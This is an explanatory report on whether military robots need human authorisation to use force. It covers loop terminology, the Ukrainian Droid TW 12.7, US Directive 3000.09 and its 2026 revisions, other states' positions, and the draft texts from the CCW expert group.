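# Human authorisation of force by military robots, and the line between armed and support robots

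## What the requirement says and the terms it uses

Armies now field robots that carry guns. Many governments, companies and campaigners hold that these robots should never use force unless a human operator authorises it. A less often stated part of the position is that support robots, such as those that carry water to a trench or wounded soldiers away from it, need no such rule and may run with little supervision.

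A Ukrainian officer with the callsign Afghan, deputy commander of a tank battalion, described the requirement for human authorisation to the BBC in a report that MyJoyOnline republished. Ground robots can move by themselves and detect the enemy, Afghan said, but the operator decides whether to open fire, because a robot might misidentify someone or attack a civilian. Others use similar words for different demands. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, a Pentagon official promises a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which leaves open which decisions are critical. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and restrictions on the rest, according to Anews. A restricted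 weapon might still fire without anyone approving the shot. No treaty has settled the matter, and states ended a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 by giving their experts two more years to work on it.

The written rules mostly leave out support robots. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not cover unarmed platforms, whether or not they drive themselves.

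### One attack, step by step

The Droid TW 12.7, from the Ukrainian company DevDroid, is an uncrewed ground vehicle that carries a heavy machine gun and moves at about 7 km/h. A Ukrainian army spokesperson cited in Defense Magazine's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Held Key Position Against Russian Assaults for 45 Days* (2026) said that one of these vehicles defended a road junction against Russian assaults for 45 days in the summer of 2025 while its operator sat roughly 10 km away.

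Military doctrine divides an attack on a target that turns up during operations into six steps, which The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* lists as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Italy maintains, in a reservation that NATO (2016) printed with its targeting doctrine, that "fix" includes identification. "Target" covers both choosing what to hit and giving permission to hit it. Counting those two separately makes seven steps, and the defence of the junction illustrates most of them.

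Finding means noticing that something is there. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) recounts how drones overhead did this at the junction and passed targeting data to the operator. Identifying means establishing whether the thing is an enemy soldier, a civilian, one of one's own, or something else. According to the Lowy Institute, DevDroid has added software to its ground robots that helps operators identify targets using several cameras, one of them thermal. Tracking means keeping the sensors and the gun on the target as it moves. Army Recognition reports that the Droid's turret tracks targets that someone has designated, steadies the weapon and computes the aim. Then a person or a machine selects this target over the others, a person authorises the attack, and the gun fires. Assessment means establishing what the burst hit and whether another is necessary.

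People in this field sort weapons by where a human stands in that sequence. With a human in the loop, the system applies force only after a person authorises that engagement. The real Droid works this way. Ukrainian officials told Rocking Robots that its remote operators decide whether to engage. With a human on the loop, the system can apply force by itself while a person watches and can stop it. To turn the Droid into such a weapon, engineers would connect the detection software to the trigger, and the operator would watch the video feed with a stop button. With a human out of the loop, the system applies force with no person authorising or supervising the engagement. DevDroid's longer-term goal is close to this. The company told the BBC that it wants machines that travel to a place, look out for advancing soldiers, engage them if necessary and come back after a set time.

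| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Machine or person | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Machine suggests, person checks | Machine | Machine |
| Track | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Person, or machine subject to approval | Machine | Machine |
| Authorise | Person, for each engagement | No approval, but a person can stop the attack | Nobody after activation |
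| Engage | Machine, on command | Machine, unless a person stops it | Machine |
| Assess | Person, using the machine's sensors | Machine, with a person watching | Machine, or a person afterwards |

The machine does the same work in the last two columns, which differ only in whether a person has a picture of events, enough time to intervene and a working link. On the ground, the link is a weak point. People still operate most ground robots remotely and need a constant connection, which enemy jamming can interrupt, as RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains. If the connection is lost, the in-the-loop Droid cannot fire, but the on-the-loop version becomes an out-of-the-loop weapon without anyone having chosen that, unless its designers made it hold fire.

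Selecting a target and authorising an attack can also be done separately, and definitions differ on which of them a person must do. The Cipher Brief counts a system as in the loop even if it selects targets itself, provided that it applies force only with human authorisation. Under the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator must select the target, or a specific group such as one particular formation of tanks, and software may then time the shot. An operator who taps "yes" on a box that software has drawn around a figure has plainly authorised the attack, but it is harder to say whether that operator has selected the target.

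The three loop terms are not agreed legal categories (Outlook India, 2026), and writers define them differently. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) treats "on the loop" as another name for semi-autonomous. It classes a sentry gun as out of the loop even though the commander can switch it off, because a human is so much less able than the machine to monitor and react. The US Department of Defense, by contrast, classes a weapon that fires by itself under supervision as autonomous. The loosest usage is in the American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026, which, NDTV reports, uses "human in the loop" for systems in which "a human initiates actions". Under that wording, someone who switched on a self-firing Droid and left it unattended would have initiated its actions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that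 no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. An assurance that a human is in the loop is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which step the human performs.

### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Under remote control, a person at a distance perceives and chooses, and the machine carries out commands. Under automation, the machine performs a fixed task by a known procedure. For example, the Droid's turret calculates how high to aim at a given range, and the same inputs produce the same answer. Under autonomy, the machine uses its sensors to carry out a task without intervention in surroundings that nobody has fully specified. A vehicle that steers itself round a fresh shell crater has some autonomy in driving. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and one vehicle can combine all three within a minute.

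"An autonomous robot" is an incomplete description because a machine may be autonomous in one function and not in another. For weapons, two functions matter most: selecting a target and applying force to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, calls these the critical functions in *Autonomous weapons*. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) bases its definition on these two alone. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a target that a person defined beforehand, does not make a weapon autonomous in this sense.

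Whether a weapon counts as autonomous does not depend on how sophisticated it is or whether it uses artificial intelligence. If a Droid drove itself to the limit of its 25 km range, detected a soldier, and kept its gun trained on the soldier until an operator pressed a button, it would not be an autonomous weapon. The ICRC does consider a landmine a rudimentary autonomous weapon, although it has no computer and does not move, because the victim's footstep sets it off and no person chooses the victim or the moment.

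### The law behind the requirement

Much of the case for requiring a human to authorise force rests on three duties in international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which apply to attacks with any weapon.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A soldier can stop being a lawful target within seconds, by surrendering or by being wounded and left defenceless. The ICRC warns that a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender and one preparing to shoulder it could look alike to a sensor.

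Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The expected harm depends on who is near the target at the time, and the advantage depends on how much the target's destruction is worth at that stage of the fighting.

Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that minimise civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. The ICRC adds that this duty may oblige an attacker to use another feasible weapon instead of an autonomous one if the other weapon would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce civilian harm.

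All three duties bind people. The treaty text addresses some of the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC applies the same reasoning to whoever carries out the attack. These people must judge whether the attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgement. They can use a machine for technical tasks but cannot delegate the legal judgement to it.

None of this requires a person to approve each shot. Whether a person is in the loop affects when the legal judgement must be made. The operator of the real Droid can judge each engagement separately, with the target on the screen. If the Droid were out of the loop, the ICRC's view is that each attack would begin at activation, so whoever switched it on would have to judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and for as long as it stayed active. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian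 forces reloaded their robots every 48 hours during the 45-day defence. A single activation would therefore have had to cover anyone who came down the road for up to two days, whether infantry, a medic or someone surrendering. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such a weapon against people would not carry a significant risk of violations, and it wants a treaty to prohibit that use. States disagree about how much of this existing law already requires.

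### Two questions, and the evidence on them

The rule rests on the assumption that the human authoriser knows something the machine does not, has time to use that knowledge, and is able to refuse. An opinion piece on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief asks at what point approval becomes a fiction because targets arrive faster than exhausted people can review them. At that point a human still gives approval, but nobody has made the judgement that the law requires. Theorists differ on what would make human control more than nominal.

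The other question is whether armed and support robots can be told apart, since the position applies a strict rule to one group and hardly any to the other. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's hobbit-named robot fired on targets up to 1.3 km away*, describes a ground robot called Frodo that first drew attention for carrying a wounded soldier and has since fired a weapon in a demonstration for border guards. Vehicles without a gun can also contribute to an attack. The drones over the junction found the targets, which doesn't require a weapon on board. Ukraine's ground robots can also lay landmines, which are rudimentary autonomous weapons. Any test for classifying robots has to account for such cases.

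Several kinds of evidence bear on the two questions. Written rules show what governments have committed themselves to and what they have left out, but not how a tired operator behaves in practice. Conceptual analysis can expose a phrase that covers several different things, or a category that fails in borderline cases, but it cannot establish how often the problem arises. Experiments are the best source of evidence about causes, because researchers can give people an automated aid, change one condition at a time, and see whether they check its output less carefully. However, the participants are not under fire and usually have less at stake than a soldier does. Accident investigators can reconstruct in detail how supervision failed in real cases, but a collection of accidents gives no failure rate, because investigators do not examine uneventful operations in the same way. Surveys record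 what the public, soldiers or specialists want and believe, which is useful for judging whether a rule has support but is much weaker evidence of whether it works.

Observation of systems in war is the most direct evidence, but it is also the hardest to check. The story of the Droid at the junction comes from the corps that used it. DroneXL (2026) reports that every one of Ukraine's armed ground robots needs an operator to authorise lethal force, while the BBC says operators control them remotely "in most cases". Outsiders seldom see the operator's screen, so they have little way to tell which description is right.

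## What national rules require

Written rules are the easiest evidence for outsiders to check. The most detailed public example is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It applies throughout the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and covers weapons from first design to use in the field. It does not guarantee that a human is always in the loop, although Pentagon officials have cited it as doing so.

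### Directive 3000.09

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, and its definition of an autonomous weapon system is nearly the same as the ICRC's. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a specific group of targets instead of a single one, such as a formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a particular model. If a commander sends a robot against three tanks that a drone has just filmed, the robot is semi-autonomous. The same robot, with the same gun and software, is autonomous if the order is to attack any tank of that model on the road.

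A weapon's classification depends on how its crew use it as well as on its design. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to a "human operator", and the 2023 text has only "operator". This changes little, because the newer glossary defines an operator as a person.

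Designers must build weapons of both classes so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or specify when they must exercise this judgment. A commander may do so hours before an attack, by deciding where to send a weapon, what to use it against and for how long. The criteria for reviewing new weapons support this reading, since they refer to human judgment in the "planning and employment processes for the weapon". Suppose an officer studied a road, concluded that no civilians used it, and switched on a self-firing gun robot for two hours. That officer might well have exercised an appropriate level of judgment, even though nobody approved the individual shots.

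Once activated, the weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intend, or else stop or obtain further input. Operators need training and an interface they can easily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so the Department of Defense does not aim for zero mistakes.

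The strongest control is a review by senior officials, who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Before development, these officials verify that the design allows for human judgment, that the targeting logic accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that plans for realistic testing exist, and that lawyers have made a preliminary review. Before fielding, they require results from tests under conditions that include an adversary's possible countermeasures, proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways, and a finished legal review.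 If an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially, it must go through the whole process again.

Weapons that operate with nobody watching, or that select people as targets, need approval, and these criteria allow the officials to give it.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review and go through ordinary procurement. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode intended for autonomous operation. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack. The 2023 version added supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. All these defensive weapons may select their own targets, but only materiel, such as incoming missiles and drones, and not people. Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of electronic attack,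 is exempt too. The directive does not apply to mines or unarmed platforms.

Variations on the Droid TW 12.7, the Ukrainian gun robot that held a road junction in 2025, show how the categories would work, although the robot is not an American weapon.

| Version of the Droid | Class under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator selects each target and orders the gun to fire | Semi-autonomous | No |
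| Software selects and shoots down drones attacking a crewed base, under supervision | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Software selects and shoots infantry, and a supervisor can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Software selects and shoots infantry with nobody supervising | Autonomous | Yes |
| An operator selects targets, but software takes over if the radio link fails | Semi-autonomous with an autonomous mode | Yes |

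In the 2012 version of the directive, the Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select and engage new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 version omits this rule. The practical difference may be small, since a weapon designed to select and engage targets by itself when jammed has an autonomous mode and so loses its exemption. Still, designers of remotely operated guns no longer have an explicit rule for lost communications, the failure they are most likely to meet.

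Any of four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The newer waiver clause omits that exception, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the armed services to have lawyers review every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon they acquire.

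It is hard to find out how the process works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, provides a partial view. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's "responsible AI" tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The office that helps teach those tenets had filled three of its ten posts.

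A failure rate cannot be estimated from ten projects out of more than 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The tenets also come from a 2021 memo, which has less force than a directive. But they are based on ethical principles that Directive 3000.09 applies to every weapon containing AI, so the answers still suggest that staff find the written safeguards hard to carry out.

### "Always in the loop"

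In a June 2026 statement to the news site NOTUS, a Defense Department official cited the directive as assurance that "a human operator has always been in the loop" wherever the department relies on autonomy, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This misdescribes the directive, which defines weapons that engage targets without further human input, sets out a procedure for approving them, and exempts some of them from that procedure.

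The assurance might still describe what American forces currently do. In another statement from the same month, carried by NDTV, the Pentagon said that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". There are reasons to doubt this too. The exemption for base and ship defences makes sense only if the armed forces have, or expect to have, supervised weapons that choose what to shoot down. *'A moral red line'?*, a November report by Rabechault and Zamora for the news agency AFP, mentions analysts who had noted the use of autonomous weapons in American attacks on Iran, though no official has confirmed it. Even if the assurance is accurate, it describes only current practice, which the Pentagon could change without breaking its own rule.

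### The changes of 2026

The Pentagon had already begun to plan for less human control. In April it approved, without announcing it, a revised doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. Bloomberg obtained the document, and its report in NDTV describes a new chapter on the future that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, the human would be on the loop. According to the chapter, the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

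These passages are a forecast and do not authorise any weapon. Anything built to match them would still have to comply with Directive 3000.09. But they do show that military planners think the armed forces may eventually stop requiring human approval of each action.

On 5 June President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The memorandum requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adopt only AI that is reliable and controllable and that respects the chain of command.

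The memorandum defines a system as controllable if people can monitor how it works and what results it produces, and can "take corrective action as needed". A system that a supervisor can stop meets that definition, and so perhaps does one whose software an analyst corrects after a bad strike. The memorandum does not require anyone to approve an attack. It does order agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of AI on which troops depend. A few months before the memorandum, the AI company Anthropic had refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons, a dispute that the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes.

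A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions about the revision. The letter from Gallego (2026) is mainly about American troops and the bases they depend on. Gallego warned that hastily fielded weapons could kill US soldiers or civilians in allied countries. An adversary might even manipulate a weapon into causing such deaths, because the host country could then withdraw US access to its bases or airspace. Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon group working on autonomous warfare had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

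Others were calmer, including Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job was to update the directive in 2022. He told NOTUS that the military could be trusted to put reliability first and that the 2023 text already allowed for new technology. He saw more value in a law making human decisions central to the use of force. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, doubted that any policy could last, since new inventions might make it obsolete within six months. Tan argued in July that the definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul.

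The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. That week, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* treated it as still to come. In late October, Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* described the order to revise the directive and repeated its existing definition of an autonomous weapon, but did not mention a new version. In mid-November, AFP still gave "appropriate levels of human judgement" as the American standard. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without announcing it, given that it kept the April doctrine private. With no new version known, the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

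On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for a US Autonomous Warfare Command, which would field uncrewed weapons in large numbers and bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations and 7 January as the deadline for sending the president a proposed commander, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Vincent reports that such a command needs legislation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) disagrees in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, saying that the president can create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, though some of the budget and purchasing powers may need a vote in Congress.

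The mission statement that Vincent quotes covers speed, scale and cost but does not mention human judgment. However, the 2023 directive requires the heads of combatant commands to use autonomous weapons in line with each weapon's testing, training and approval. The new commander would have the same duty unless the rewrite removes it.

### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress has so far enacted reporting requirements. Section 1061 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or its successor. Each notice must give the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026,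 Section 1061*).

The notice comes after the waiver is granted, so a weapon could be in use for weeks before Congress hears of it. The notice also covers only waivers, so if officials decide that a weapon is exempt, they need no waiver and send no notice. The same section partly closes that gap by adding legal reviews to the reports that Congress already receives on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

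The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed further requirements in June 2026, in its draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior review into law. It would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would have to send them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would create a repository of failures and near misses.

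NOTUS objects that the bill does not spell out what human judgment would look like. The objection is fair for the decision to attack, because none of the listed features settles what a person must know or consider beforehand. But the list would stop senior officials from approving a weapon that nobody can supervise, which the directive allows. In effect, the bill would make a human on the loop the minimum. It would not require a human in the loop, except that it bars AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee otherwise favours these technologies and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them.

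Enforcement would depend partly on the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to confirm that weapons work as intended against an adversary who adapts. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The bill had not become law by mid-November. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that on 17 November Senator Tim Kaine expected it to "get resolved at the same time" as the defence spending bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the future of both bills uncertain. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control on 3 January, when any bill that has not passed lapses. If the bill lapses, its provisions on autonomous weapons would have a good chance of returning. They largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services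 Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### Other countries

The other countries considered here have published nothing as detailed as the American directive. Their positions appear in policy papers, diplomatic submissions and officials' remarks, which are weaker evidence of what a soldier is allowed to do.

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its policy in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The ministry opposes weapons that operate without meaningful, context-appropriate human involvement, and British governments have repeatedly denied any intention to develop fully autonomous weapons. Human involvement can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. Britain may now be loosening this position. A Russian-language article, 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, cites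 the Financial Times as reporting that Britain may allow AI to choose targets in war, but this second-hand account is one line long and doesn't show what ministers have in mind. Such a step would not necessarily break the 2022 policy, since letting a machine pick targets within limits set by a commander already seems compatible with it.

France's stated policy goes further. Rabechault and Zamora report that France maintains that a human must remain in the decision-making loop, and that it rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones. Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien, deputy director of the defence ministry's AI agency, told them that a military commander always exercises "appropriate control", whose scope varies with the system and the situation. A French commander may therefore have considerable room to decide how directly a person must be involved in the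 decision to fire.

China wants to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defines them very narrowly. In a working paper for the Geneva talks in 2022, it listed five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, it operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. If all five must hold, the definition describes a weapon that hardly any army would want. A Droid that selected and shot soldiers by itself would fall outside the prohibition if it had a working off switch or if its software did not learn in the field. For "acceptable" weapons, the paper requires that people can suspend them at any time and that their use complies with the law of armed conflict. This is a negotiating position and does not show what Chinese commanders must do.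 In tv3.lt's *Rusija ir Ukraina jau išbando, o JT ieško būdų apriboti*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes China's approach as carefully maintained ambiguity.

The talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 did not clear this up. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks recorded that agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Even if both governments stand by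 Bessent's version, the requirement is weak, because whoever switches on an autonomous weapon is "involved" in what it does.

Russia has argued in its papers for the Geneva talks that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Israel also considers existing law enough, though its delegates have said that people will exercise judgment over the life cycle of such weapons. In October 2026, Russia, Israel and the United States voted against a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on rules, while China abstained, tv3.lt reports.

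Ukraine's position comes mostly from officials' descriptions of current practice. They say the operators of armed ground robots decide whether to fire. The defence ministry has been less exact about drones. It said in September 2026 that a human decides whether to use AI guidance, according to Hindustan Times. In tests that month, each drone had to detect and lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. That decision could mean approving the particular vehicle as a target, or only turning the software on.

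### Approval, judgment or existing law

None of these seven countries has published a general rule that a person must approve each attack. Ukraine's practice comes closest, if its officials describe its ground robots correctly, but they report what operators do now and have not pointed to a rule that requires it. France comes closest in principle because it calls for a human in the decision-making loop. However, the "appropriate control" it expects of commanders is flexible, so it is safer to class France with the countries that require human judgment somewhere in the process.

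The United States and Britain clearly belong in that class. Both accept that a commander can exercise the necessary judgment before the weapon finds its target, but only the United States backs its standard with a published review procedure. China belongs in it based only on its diplomatic paper, in which it asks for the power to suspend a weapon but not for a decision about each target.

Russia requires compliance with existing law and leaves the form of human control to each state. Israel's position is less clear, because its delegates' remarks about human judgment resemble the American standard but read more like a prediction about how armies will behave than an obligation. Existing law is therefore the only firm requirement that Israel acknowledges.

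## What states have agreed in treaty talks

States have not agreed on an international rule that a person must approve each attack, and national policies also lack this rule. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and laser weapons. Its 128 states parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision.

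The parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which adopted guiding principles in 2019, including that humans remain responsible for the use of autonomous weapons. At the 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States and others resisted outlawing these weapons, and states did little more than reaffirm the principles, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

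In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to write, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let the experts draft possible treaty terms without any government conceding that there would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the process in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

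The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has pushed for further action, although its resolutions are not binding. In 2025 it called on the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements with a view to future negotiations. The resolution received 156 votes in favour, and Stop Killer Robots (2025) called it a "modest approach" that did not prejudge the experts' work. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in the Assembly's First Committee to negotiate an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement carried by Anews.

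### The draft of December 2025

The *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is the fullest version of the work of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). Its wording had only provisional consensus, and no part would be final until the whole text was.

The first of its five parts describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". An unarmed supply robot falls outside this description, but a camera drone that finds targets for a self-firing gun might count as one of the components.

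Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that In den Bosch dropped the word "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December, and that some observers objected to its return. If a weapon has to perform all three functions to count, an army could give a person a token role in identification and argue that the rules no longer apply. The draft partly prevents this, since a weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the group should drop the word again. It makes little sense to ask whether the person or the machine "identifies" a target, because people do some of the identifying before launch, when they build a profile of the target, and the machine does the rest when it matches what it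 senses against that profile.

The second part affirms that humanitarian law applies in full and that its duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines.

The third part contains the prohibitions and control measures. Most of the prohibitions repeat existing law. States may not aim autonomous weapons at civilians, or use ones that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. A more specific clause bans the use of a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The crew of the Droid, the Ukrainian gun robot described earlier, would have trouble satisfying this clause if engineers had let it fire by itself and the crew could not tell how its software would react to a farmer carrying a spade. The draft would also stop states from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully, except in small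 numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. Acheson reports that some observers saw this exception as a loophole.

For the weapons that remain lawful, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Article 36, a campaign group, described such terms as shorthand that needs specific obligations to give it substance, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The draft supplies some, as measures that states "should" take:

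- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethics.
- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon can carry out autonomously.
- Prevent it from changing its mission significantly without human intervention, for instance by learning in the field.
- Make sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
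- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

A commander could meet most of these measures by restricting a self-firing Droid to one road for two hours. Because of the "and/or", a timer that shut the robot down after those two hours might be enough even if nobody could reach it before then. Read literally, the last measure would keep the Droid from firing on infantry by itself, because a soldier is not an object. But it was one recommendation in a list, not backed by a ban on targeting people, and it was no longer in the draft by July 2026.

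The remaining two parts, on preparation and accountability, call for legal reviews, realistic testing, training, understandable controls and the investigation of incidents. They also call on states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Much of this is again worded as what states "should" do, and Acheson reports that some observers wanted obligations on reviews, testing and training.

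### The text adopted in September 2026

The experts adopted their final report, which is not binding, in the early hours of 5 September. It is officially dated 4 September because In den Bosch had proposed the previous afternoon that they "stop the clock".

InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) gives part of the adopted characterisation in Greek, which translates roughly as "one or more" weapons that can work together to "identify, select and engage a target with the use of force, without human intervention". In a session transcribed by the United Nations, before the group adopted the report by consensus, In den Bosch put on record that the group understood the words "is capable of" to apply to the whole description, so the designers' purpose and the weapon's main function do not matter. A Droid that its operator normally fires by remote control would therefore count if it also had a mode for choosing targets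 and firing on its own.

The 2026 drafts added an exception for weapons sent against a target or "specific group of targets" that people have chosen. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation that the attackers have identified. The exception does not apply if people choose only a category, such as tanks, and the machine decides which objects belong to it. This boundary is close to the one between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons in the American directive.

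According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland warned that the exception would leave dangerous weapons outside the rules. The longer a weapon operates, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes. A squad that an operator picked out at noon may have surrendered by two o'clock, or civilians may have joined it. Brazil proposed taking the time and circumstances of the attack into account, but the understanding that In den Bosch recorded sets no time limit.

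States also argued over whether to keep the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping it, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, while most states wanted to remove it. The compromise in the drafts kept the word in the weapons' name but also covered weapons used only to injure people or destroy objects.

States disagreed more seriously over human control. The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment", and the change of order was deliberate. According to a United Nations transcript, Israel told the group that the older phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Israel argued that people can exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Greece preferred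 the original but accepted the new order because the draft made clear that humans exercise the control.

When In den Bosch presented the adopted report the following week, he said its control clause requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. He added that the text specifies how people exercise both and lists relevant measures.

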